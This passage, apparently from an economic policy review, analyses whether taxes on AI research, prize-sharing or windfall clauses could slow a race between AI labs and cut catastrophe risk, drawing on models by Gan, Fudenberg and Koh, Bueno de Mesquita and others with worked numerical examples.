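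That result holds only if the people running each firm count a loss much larger than the prize. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so a company that considers only their financial losses may have an expected loss well below its expected prize. The same tax would then slow its research without stopping it.

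## How large is the catastrophe part of the tax beside the ordinary racing part?

A tax on AI research would have to correct two problems. Each developer takes business from its rivals, and each adds to a danger they all share. The last section used invented numbers to show how the two problems combine. Gan compares their sizes in a model of three AI labs that takes its main inputs from a published scenario. In his main case, competition for business is the main reason the labs go too fast, though the answer changes with the level of danger and the method of accounting.

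### What a month of delay is worth

The three labs race through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power (compute) on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A lab that puts half its compute into capability research finishes in 18 months. If all three go at that speed, there is a 75% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all their stakes.

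A lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, so halving its research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only four months. Meanwhile, safety knowledge keeps growing, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. In Gan's main case, the lower hazard outweighs the longer exposure to it.

He measures the benefit of delay by the *value of a month*, M, which is how much one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard. (The cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.) When the labs spend half their compute on research, M is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. If all three labs took a month longer, the cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to about 1.3 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73%. At slower speeds, less danger is left to remove, so M is smaller.

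If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as a single lab's business. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by eᵏ, where k is the *contest sensitivity*. Gan sets k at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. If three labs would otherwise finish together, that lead over both rivals would raise a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%.

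### Where racing labs stop

Suppose a lab considers finishing one month earlier while its rivals keep their present speed. The lab produces a third of the industry's hazard, so its extra speed raises the cumulative hazard by M/3, or M/n with n labs. Its expected stake (its business plus its chance of the prize) falls by the same proportion.

In return, the lab gets its stake a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r, here 0.25%. A month's lead also raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is one and a half times the lab's expected stake, so the better chance is worth another 2.5%. In general, this gain is k(n − 1)p/n, where p is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half.

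The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

M/n = r + k(n − 1)p/n

Multiplying by n gives Gan's condition for a racing equilibrium:

M = nr + k(n − 1)p

If the labs instead chose one research share for all, a faster pace would not change any lab's chance of winning, and they would count the whole hazard. So M = r at the joint optimum.

With these numbers, racing labs stop where M is 8.3% a month, while the joint optimum is at 0.25%. Gan divides the 8.3 into 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they acted jointly. At the joint optimum, the labs would spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. On these figures, racing destroys about 70% of the labs' combined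 expected payoff, compared with 7% in the worked patent race.

### Why the order of removal matters

By this division, the contest accounts for 94% of the gap between 8.3 and 0.25, but the figure of 7.5 overstates the contest's effect on its own. A better chance of the prize is worth only 2.5% of the lab's stake per month. That becomes 7.5 because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so the hazard has to be three times as large to offset any gain from speed. The two effects multiply. The contest raises the stopping point elevenfold, from 0.25% to 2.75%, and the hazard externality then triples it.

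Gan also removes the forces one at a time. He removes the contest by awarding the prize through a lottery, and the hazard externality by making each lab count the full hazard of its own research. The table gives the results for a 75% and a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Forces at work | Research share (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (75% case) | Research share (25% case) | Chance of catastrophe (25% case) |
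|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | 10% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | 8% |
| Neither (joint optimum) | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the joint optimum. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In the 25% case, it accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. The contest multiplies the stopping point by 2.3 in this case, less than the threefold effect of the hazard externality.

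The contest matters more when the research is more dangerous because Gan infers k instead of measuring it. He assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and works out what k would make them do so. If research at that pace is very dangerous, only a strong pull from the prize can explain why labs choose it. If it is less dangerous, a weaker pull is enough, so his k falls from 0.075 to about 0.01 even though the market for AI is the same in both cases.

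When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if a lottery decided who won the prize, so no value of k fits. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. He argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates, but anyone who thinks it is about 10% can't use his model to blame the contest.

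### Adding labs

With two labs, the research share in the racing equilibrium is 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the labs spend everything except the fixed safety share on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Each lab works harder when it has more rivals, as in Lee and Wilde's patent race. Here it also does so because a lab in a larger industry takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard.

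This calculation assumes that adding a lab leaves the industry's total hazard at a given speed unchanged, so each lab becomes less dangerous as others enter. When Gan instead keeps each lab's hazard fixed, the contest's part of the stopping point peaks at three labs, and research shares can fall as more enter. Total risk still rises up to five labs, the most he reports, because there are more sources of danger.

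### Turning the gap into a tax

Gan does not propose a tax, but his model implies one. At the joint optimum, a lab that finished a month earlier would gain r + k(n − 1)p/n and lose only r/n through the added hazard. A charge equal to the difference would remove the temptation:

t = r(1 − 1/n) + k(n − 1)p/n

The charge is about 2.7% of a lab's expected stake for each month of earlier arrival. The catastrophe part, 0.17%, covers the harm that the lab's extra speed does to its two rivals through the hazard. The racing part, 2.5%, covers the reduction in their chances of winning. The government would return the revenue to the labs in equal lump sums, so the charge would affect their speed without making them poorer as a group.

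Suppose each lab's business would be worth $500 billion and the prize $1.5 trillion. After adjusting for discounting and the risk of catastrophe, a lab's expected stake at the joint optimum is about $790 billion, and the charge is about $21 billion a month.

The catastrophe hazard accounts for only 6% of this charge because the charge is calculated at the joint optimum, where the labs have already slowed until another month of delay would remove very little danger. At the racing speed, when a lab finishes a month earlier, its two rivals lose a total of 5.5% of a stake through the hazard and 2.5% through the contest, so the catastrophe part is more than twice as large as the racing part.

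In Gan's model, the contest is harmful only because it pushes the labs into danger. The labs' payoffs include no research costs, so if the research were safe, they would all gain from going as fast as possible and there would be nothing to correct. In an ordinary patent race, by contrast, the crowding effect wastes money even if the research is safe.

In the 25% case, the charge falls to about 0.5% a month, and a third of that is for the hazard. It falls only because k is smaller, since the level of danger does not appear in the formula. If the market rewarded a head start as strongly as k = 0.075 implies, the charge would be 2.7% in both cases, and only the date of the joint optimum would differ. The number of labs also has little effect on the charge, which would be 2.4% with two labs and 2.6% with four.

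A fixed charge of 2.7% a month makes the first month of extra speed unprofitable, but it would not keep the labs at the joint optimum. A lab could still gain by finishing a year early, which would raise its expected stake by about 35% and add 32% in charges, or a year late, which would lower its stake by about 26% and save 32%. The government could prevent both by charging about 2.9% for each month before the 69-month date and offering no reward for finishing after it. No lab would then gain by changing its speed, so none would have to pay.

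Counting the harm to people outside the labs would make the best date later than the joint optimum, but the formula's rate would rise to at most 2.75%. The charge has to cancel what a lab gains from speed, minus what it expects to lose through its own hazard. That expected loss is already only 0.08% a month at the joint optimum, so a later date can reduce it only slightly. Counting what outsiders gain from getting AI sooner would favour an earlier date and a lower charge.

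Sixty-nine months may be longer than competition from abroad allows. Gan calculates that if the labs can delay by no more than a year, their best plan takes 30 months and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. A charge of only about 1.3% a month would hold them to that date, because at that speed each lab's own research puts it at more risk. The charge would have to cover every lab, because if just one slowed to the joint optimum, the others would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

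### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output. The stopping points are easy to verify by hand, but the research shares and chances of catastrophe depend on the code and the inputs.

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses its uncertainty. The project also guesses that regulators could reduce the risk to about 40% by capping each company's risk, while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan instead uses 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculates from it how fast safety research reduces the hazard. The value of a month therefore depends on a figure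 that its source gave for a different policy.

The racing equilibrium at a 50% research share disappears if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the risk after the pause is above about 49%. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so going faster avoids more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spent 50% on research would do better either to go as fast as possible or to slow almost to a stop. If k stays at 0.075 instead of being refitted, there is a racing equilibrium at every takeoff length Gan tests, from nine months to 36, and the contest's average share of the gap stays at about 65%.

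Evidence from the market for AI could help settle how large k is. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The leading model typically kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. Furman observed in the Harvard Gazette that people had to join Facebook if their friends were on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude. Both suggest that a head start may not be worth much. However, *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, concludes that customers build their work around the first model that solves a real problem for them and then find it hard to switch.

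None of this measures k directly, because the model's prize goes to whoever leads after the takeoff, when the market may be very different. If k were half as large, the labs would race at a research share of 8%, the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, and the charge would be 1.4% a month. If k were twice as large, the labs would go as fast as they could and the charge would be 5.2% a month.

Fixing safety research at 5% of compute also matters. Customers' payments do not count in the labs' payoffs, so a lab that could choose would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, which no real company would do. Gan tests a rule that raises every lab's safety share to 25%. The labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. When the contest is removed first, its share of the gap hardly changes. Gan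 examines how labs divide compute between customers and research in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

His labs also choose one research share at the start and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and they do not race forever when the hazard is high, though holding back is harder if they can hide their progress. This casts most doubt on the 75% case, where the contest looks most important, because labs facing that much danger might not keep racing at full speed.

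A constant share also times the delay badly. The AI Futures Project points out that most of the added time comes early in the takeoff, when the systems are less capable, but slowing down is most useful near the end. In Gan's main case, three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months. A charge that started low and rose as the systems became more capable could therefore remove more of the hazard for the same total delay, if the government could tell how capable each lab's systems were.

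## When would a research tax fail to make an AI race safer?

A charge on speed makes the race safer in Gan's model partly because every lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety, however much tax it pays. A real developer that needed to save money might cut its safety work first. In some models of AI races, developers can choose to do this, and a tax that shrinks research can make a catastrophe more likely.

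### Safety that costs speed

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Tan cites it for the argument that intense competition pushes companies or countries to give up safety for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models the same type of race. Each firm has a capability, c, which is how fast it could develop a very powerful AI system without precautions. Precautions slow a firm down, the fastest firm wins, and an unsafe winner may cause a disaster.

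In a simple version, each firm chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 and has a speed of c − s. If it wins, its system is safe with probability s. A firm values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call *enmity*. When e is 1, a firm thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

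s = Δ/e

The leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead and e is the level of enmity. If the top two teams have capabilities of 3 and 2.4 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity fell to 0.75, the chance would fall to 20%.

A tax on research could reduce a firm's capability, which depends on money as well as talent. If the tax cut both firms' capabilities by a third, to 2 and 1.6, the gap between them would shrink from 0.6 to 0.4. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 60%, because the leader would have a smaller lead to trade for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* likewise notes that when capabilities can be higher, firms probably need to give up a smaller proportion of their speed to reach a given level of safety.

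The tax does harm here because precautions reduce speed by a fixed amount. If they reduced it by a fixed proportion, cutting both capabilities by a third would leave the safety level unchanged. Delay has no value of its own in either version, since nobody learns anything about safety during the race.

### Dividing scarce resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the *conditional risk*, which is the chance that AGI is catastrophic once somebody has built it.

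Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI and extra resources make it safer, while above that number they expect to lose from AGI and extra resources make it more dangerous. Firms above that number race anyway, like Tan's players, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out (Dziuda, in UChicago Harris, 2026).

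An example with the same ingredients shows where the change of sign can come from. Let R be the yearly success rate that a firm would have if it spent all its resources on speed. If it spends a share a on speed, it succeeds at rate aR, and its system has a chance a of being catastrophic. Winning safely is worth V, and a catastrophe costs every firm D, whoever causes it. When n firms all choose the same share, each one's expected payoff at the moment somebody wins is

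(1 − a)V/n − aD

A firm that moves resources from safety to speed improves its chance of winning, makes its own system more dangerous, and brings the end of the race closer. If the payoff above is positive, the firm wants the race to end soon, which is a reason to spend on speed; if it is negative, the firm wants to delay the end, which is a reason to spend on safety. Both reasons weaken when firms have plenty of resources, because the race will be over soon anyway. Extra resources therefore move spending towards safety when firms expect to gain from AGI, and towards speed when they expect to lose.

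In equilibrium, the share spent on speed satisfies

r[V − 2a(V + D)] + aR[(n − 1)(1 − a)V − na(V + D)] = 0

where r is the discount rate. Both brackets are zero when n = 2 + V/D, which is the critical number of firms in this example. With that many firms, resources have no effect on conditional risk. The next table takes V and D to be $100 million each, so that the critical number is three, and a discount rate of 5%.

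| Firms | Conditional risk with ample resources (R = 0.4) | Conditional risk after losing three quarters of them (R = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 29.0% | 28.1% |

A tax that took three quarters of each firm's resources would extend the two-firm race from about 6 years to about 22 and make the resulting system slightly more dangerous. With six firms, the same tax would make the system slightly safer. In both cases, conditional risk changes little for such a large tax. How much it changes depends on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured for AGI.

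It is hard to tell whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number, because that number depends on how much a firm would lose in a catastrophe relative to the value of the prize. If a firm would lose half the prize's value, the critical number is four, and taxing the resources of three developers would raise conditional risk. If it would lose twice the prize's value, the critical number is 2.5, and the same tax would lower conditional risk. Companies that consider only their shareholders' money can lose only a limited amount, so they are more likely to be in the range where the tax raises conditional risk.

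Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous. In the example, conditional risk would rise from 21.6% to 26.7% if four firms shared the resources of the two in the first row. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

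That advice depends on the model. In an earlier one, Polborn (2025) found that recklessness requires at least two competitors but that adding more reduces it. So if a tax drove some firms out of the race, the two models would give different predictions about whether the rest became safer. The change of sign has more support, because *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds something similar for the price of computing power. A higher price makes identical developers safer only if scaling up all their work would make their systems less safe.

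### Taxing profits or taxing progress

In the models above, firms choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other during the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let them react by stopping permanently. The danger ends once both have stopped, but each firm keeps earning profits from what it has already built.

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other earns $100 million a year in profit. At a discount rate of 5%, the second firm's business would be worth $2 billion if it stopped too. Another year of advancing would permanently raise its profits by 8%, which is worth $160 million, but would also carry a 3% risk of losing the whole business, an expected loss of about $60 million. The firm keeps advancing because the gain is larger than the expected loss.

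In general, let π be yearly profit, g the proportional gain in profit from a year of advancing and λ the hazard. The firm advances as long as

gπ/r > λπ/r

and since π/r appears on both sides, this reduces to g > λ. It stops when the hazard catches up with the proportional gain.

A proportional tax on profits does not change this decision. At a rate of 50%, the year's gain falls from $160 million to $80 million and the expected loss falls from $60 million to $30 million. Because the tax reduces both by the same proportion, the gain still exceeds the expected loss at any rate below 100%, and the firm still advances.

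A charge of t for each year that the firm spends advancing does affect it, because a firm that stops no longer pays. The firm now advances only if

g > λ + rt/π

In the example, the charge has to close a gap of five percentage points between the gain and the hazard. If r is 0.05 and π is $100 million, t must be $100 million, the firm's entire yearly profit. If the firm's profits doubled and the two rates stayed the same, the charge would have to double too.

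Even larger charges may be needed when progress is very profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example, where the gain is 0.8 and the hazard starts at 0.2, firms that race until the latest stopping time of 3.5 face a 78% chance of disaster before then. With a discount rate of 0.1, a charge equal to current profit would lower the latest stopping time to 3.1 and the chance of disaster to 71%. The charge would have to be six times the firms' profit to stop them at the start.

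The profit tax has no effect in this model because a disaster destroys only profits. People who run AI companies may also fear for their own lives and families, and no tax reduces that loss. In the case with profits of $100 million, suppose they would count that loss as equivalent to another $1,000 million. The expected loss from a year of advancing is then $90 million, still less than the gain, but a profit tax of 70% would lower both the gain and the expected loss to $48 million. Above that rate, the firm would stop advancing. A profit tax would also discourage progress if firms had to pay for research and could not deduct the cost.

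### Stopping together

When advancing is very profitable compared with its danger, a firm wants to keep advancing regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is greater, each firm would stop if it knew the other would, but it is difficult to get both to stop. The next table uses another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples to show a firm's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. The discount rate is 10%.

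| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Firm never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

Stopping is by far a firm's best choice if its rival also stops, but if the rival never does, the firm is slightly better off racing. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that stops alone gives up profits without removing the danger. A firm will stop first only if it expects its rival to find out and follow.

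In this example, a delay in learning that a rival has stopped can by itself keep both firms racing until disaster only if the delay averages more than 15 years. The limit is so long because stopping together is worth far more than racing. A less dangerous technology would shorten it, to six years if the hazard were 0.55 a year, just above the 50% gain from a firm's own progress. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that greater danger makes cooperation easier to sustain.

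Mistrust matters even when news arrives faster. If news takes two years on average, a firm would rather stop first than race forever if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival is rational rather than reckless. If both firms put that chance below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they put it between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever.

These percentages are low because the gain from stopping together is so large. They would be higher for a technology that was only slightly too dangerous. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks about a pause suggest that the harder part for real developers is finding an agreement they can enforce.

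A charge on advancing helps with both problems. If a firm has to pay 20% of its current profit for as long as it keeps advancing, racing forever is worth 0.94 years of profit instead of 1.18. The firm will then stop first if it sees at least an 8% chance that its rival is rational, down from 17% without the charge. At a charge of 37%, it would stop even if it were certain that its rival would not, so it would no longer need to trust its rival or receive any news. A tax on all profits would not change the firm's decision, because it would reduce every figure in the table by the same proportion.

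The charge can be much smaller here than the 100% of profit in the earlier case because the danger already gives each firm a strong reason to stop. It is therefore most effective when the firms themselves have a lot to fear. When most of the danger falls on other people, the race looks profitable and carries little risk for the firms, so the charge has to cancel nearly all the gain from advancing.

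To collect the charge, a government must know which firms are still advancing. It could publish that information, but this would not always be enough to make firms stop. In the example, two firms each see about an 8% chance that the other is rational. They can both stop on an agreed date if news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm would be willing to stop first only if news took less than seven months. A 20% charge makes waiting for proof more expensive, and in this example that is enough to make stopping possible in the middle range too.

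A research tax could also come too late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that systems more advanced than current safety knowledge stay dangerous during a pause until that knowledge catches up. A tax introduced after firms had built such systems would prevent further danger but leave firms exposed to the existing danger. A firm that hides new capabilities until it deploys them can also build up a lead before its rival reacts, and a tax that applied only to released systems would do little to prevent this.

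### When less research does mean less risk

If firms divide their resources between speed and safety, the government can tax speed alone. In the earlier example with V and D at $100 million and ample resources, suppose it charges each firm $20 million a year per unit of success rate and leaves safety spending untaxed. Conditional risk then falls from 21.6% to 17.5% with two firms, from 25% to 20% with three, and from 29% to 23% with six. The direction of the effect no longer depends on the critical number, because the firms move resources into safety instead of losing them.

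This charge is a research tax in the strict sense because it applies to research intensity. A tax on the whole research budget, or on all the computing power a developer uses, is easier to collect but makes safety work more expensive. An exemption for safety work would help only if officials could tell that work apart from other research. For instance, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Developers would also have good reason to classify as much of their work as possible as safety research.

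A research tax also makes sense only if firms are moving too fast. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, but can also make them wait too long, because each wants to learn from its rivals' experience first. A tax that discouraged deployment would make the delay worse.

Defenders of a research tax can reply that effort and risk move together in practice, even if they need not in theory. Developers in less of a hurry have more time for testing, and outside researchers have more time to find problems. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures supports part of this, since scientists under more competitive pressure did worse work. But the pressure in their model came from the gap in credit between first and second place. A tax on research effort doesn't change that gap, so developers might do less research and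 still rush it.

Gan's figures support the reply more directly. In his model, the chance of catastrophe is still 54% when every racing lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, but it falls to 4% if the labs also follow a common pace. Slowing the labs in this model reduces the danger far more than making them spend more on safety.

He assumes that a lab does not cut its safety work in response to a tax. If a lab did halve the computing power it spent on safety research, his other assumptions imply that its safety learning would slow by only about 15%, because half of that learning continues without any dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it.

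Suppose a tax makes all the labs halve their capability research, which delays the end of the takeoff by four months. If they also halve their safety research, the delay gives them less than one extra month's worth of safety learning. If they cut safety research by more than about 60%, they finish knowing less about safety than they would have without the tax, and they will have spent longer exposed to dangerous systems.

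## Is it better to tax effort, shrink the prize or cap speed?

Besides taxing research, a government could slow a race by shrinking the prize or capping the speed of research. In the basic patent race, a research tax works like a cut in the prize. In the worked case, two firms race for $100 million. If they care only about their average return, taking $37.5 million from the winner would hold both firms to the best intensity of 0.05, just as the tax of 37.5 does.

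In practice, a government can tell who won a race more easily than it can measure effort. But the winner of an AI race might be too powerful to tax, and a catastrophe might leave nothing to collect.

### Taxing effort

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend taxing AI. They model the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. A team that invests x while its rivals invest y wins with probability

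p = ax / (b + x + y)

Here a is the team's best possible chance, and b measures how hard the research is. When b is large, even a team with no rivals has to spend heavily to bring its chance close to a.

Each team wants the highest chance of winning that doesn't lose it money on average, so it invests until its expected winnings only just cover its costs. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, that happens when total investment reaches a/c − b. The team with the highest value of a/c − b invests that amount, and any other team would lose money by joining in. (If several teams tie for the highest value, they can divide the investment among them in any way.)

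The tax takes a share t of the winner's prize. Naudé and Dimitri set t at 1 − f, where f is the government's rating, from 0 to 1, of how friendly the AGI is to human interests. The tax lowers the winning team's investment to (1 − t)a/c − b. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, a unit of investment costs $10 billion, a is 50% and b is one unit. Without a tax, the team invests $40 billion and has a 40% chance of success. A 50% tax cuts its investment to $15 billion and its chance to 30%. With an 80% tax, it invests nothing.

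The model therefore supports the claim that a tax reduces research and makes AGI less likely, but not the claim that it makes AGI friendlier, because teams in the model cannot choose f. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that the version published in 2020 does not discuss safety. If teams could choose f, the tax would give them a reason to be careful, since a team in the example that raised its rating from 0.5 to 0.75 would keep another $25 billion if it won. But the government would have to rate the system after a team had built it, and then collect the heaviest tax from the owner of the most dangerous system.

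Naudé and Dimitri also suggest a second prize for useful results that fall short of AGI, which would work against the tax. In the example, a second prize worth a fifth of the first, with the same 50% ceiling on the chance of winning it, would raise investment from $40 billion to $50 billion and the chance of AGI from 40% to about 42%. They accept that it makes AGI more likely, but expect the extra spending to improve quality, which the model also leaves out. There also usually isn't much of a race for the tax to correct. When one team is better than the rest, it invests alone, and it spends so much because it wants to win rather than to make a profit. In the example, a team that wanted profit and had no serious rival would invest only about $12 billion.

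*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a charge that labs would pay voluntarily. A regulator would arrange deals in which labs share chips, data or designs. Because each deal brings AGI sooner, the regulator would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the speed-up and spend the money on safety research. Labs would pay if the fee were less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Suppose a deal adds 1% to the value of two labs worth $1 trillion each and brings AGI forward by about five weeks. If each year of waiting cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 3.7 percentage points, the fee is $37 billion and the gain only $20 billion, so the labs turn the deal down. The fee has then worked as intended by preventing a deal that would do more harm than good, but it raises no money for safety research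 and leaves the labs' own research untaxed. Kapelko also shows that if too much of the funded safety work makes AI more capable as well, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work.

A compulsory tax on effort needs a measure of effort, and computing power is the obvious candidate. But a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and build stronger models. A tax on every chip would be the easiest to collect, but it would give a lab no reason to move chips from research to customers. In Gan's main case, 45% of each lab's computing power serves customers, so nearly half of the tax would fall on work that doesn't speed up the race.

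A tax on only the chips used for research would be better targeted but harder to check. A lab can use the same model on the same chips to answer customers in the morning and write its own research code in the afternoon. As AI systems do more of the research, an inspector can learn less about whether a chip is being used for research from the kind of computation it performs.

One compromise would be to tax all computing power and refund the tax on work sold to outside customers. The lab would have to show, using sales invoices, that its chips were serving customers, so officials would not have to find the research. To avoid the tax, a lab might still sell computing power cheaply to a friendly company that did research on its behalf. Safety work would need a separate exemption.

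The rate per chip would also have to change. Gan assumes that AI research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff for the same computing power, though each extra chip adds less as a lab acquires more. Over 18 months, the progress from one more chip grows by a factor of about 3.5. A constant charge per chip would therefore shrink relative to that progress, just as the systems became more dangerous.

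### Shrinking the prize

A tax on the winner leaves the racers poorer, even when it stops them wasting money. Dale Mortensen's *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games* (1982) offers a way round this, which is to have the winner compensate the losers. Each loser receives U, the value of the place in the race that it has just lost. With n firms, the winner pays out (n − 1)U and gives up its own place, so each firm raises its intensity until

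c′(h) = V − (n − 1)U − U = V − nU

This is the rule for the joint optimum. A firm that loses is no worse off than it was just before it lost, so the winner has paid for all the harm it did to its rivals.

In the worked case, the winner pays the loser $25 million and keeps $75 million. Both firms choose an intensity of 0.05. Each firm's expected payoff is $25 million, compared with $23.2 million without any policy and $12.5 million with the tax.

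Doraszelski shows that this is one of many pairs of rewards that lead firms to the best intensity. He proves that a planner can always find a pair that adds up to less than the invention's social value. In the worked example, the winner's reward has to be $62.5 million plus half of the loser's reward. The table lists some of these pairs, in millions of dollars.

| Winner's reward | Loser's reward | Left for the government | Each firm's expected payoff |
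|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 73.2 | 21.5 | 5.3 | 23.2 |
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 90 | 55 | −45 | 40 |

The government can therefore correct the firms' effort and decide separately how rich to make them. With the rewards in the second row, firms do as well as in an untaxed race, and the government still keeps some money. In the last row, the government adds $45 million, and the firms still don't overspend, because losing is now almost as attractive as winning. In Doraszelski's example, the winner's reward has to fall by about half if the loser gets nothing, but by less than a third if the loser gets the amount taken from the winner.

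Generous payments to losers also attract entrants. With set-up costs of $10 million, the best number of firms in the worked case is two, but four enter when there is no policy and six enter if winners fully compensate losers. Each of the six works at the right intensity for a group of that size, but their combined payoff after set-up costs is $6.7 million, compared with $9.1 million for the four firms under no policy. Compensation therefore needs a limit on who may claim it. This matters less in AI, where few companies can afford to enter, but a guaranteed share of the winner's profits might persuade more to try.

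The nearest equivalent for AI is the *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under it, AI developers would promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the earlier race, in which firms give up safety for speed and the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, its enmity towards its rival.

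Let w be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how bad the firms think the donation is, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause makes firms behave as though their enmity were

e(1 − w) / (1 − wd)

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 40% without a clause. If firms value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep, giving away half the prize cuts that chance to 10%. Giving away 57% eliminates it and raises even the leader's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.71, because a safer victory more than makes up for the donation.

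The clause works because the loser also values what the money buys, which makes losing less bad. If firms thought the donation worthless, d would be 1, the fraction above would equal e, and the clause would have no effect, however large the pledge. A tax that took half the prize and spent it on something the firms didn't care about would also have no effect. In a patent race, the same tax would slow firms down, because a smaller prize justifies less spending on research. In this model, firms gain speed by giving up safety instead of spending money, and the tax reduces the value of winning and losing in the same proportion.

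Firms might be persuaded to sign if the clause took effect only once every competitor had joined. They have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and would seldom want to leave after learning who was ahead. Enforcing the clause would be harder, because a winner with an enormous windfall may be able to disrupt the courts that are supposed to make it pay.

Tan asks how much sharing would stop two players deploying AGI too early. If the follower gets a share S of the prize from a safe system, a player deploys once the prize reaches

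I / (p(1 − 2S))

where I is the cost of deployment and p the chance that the system is safe. The next table uses the earlier figures: a cost of $10 billion, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of $200 billion for each player in a catastrophe.

| Follower's share | Prize at which players deploy ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 |
| 50% | never |

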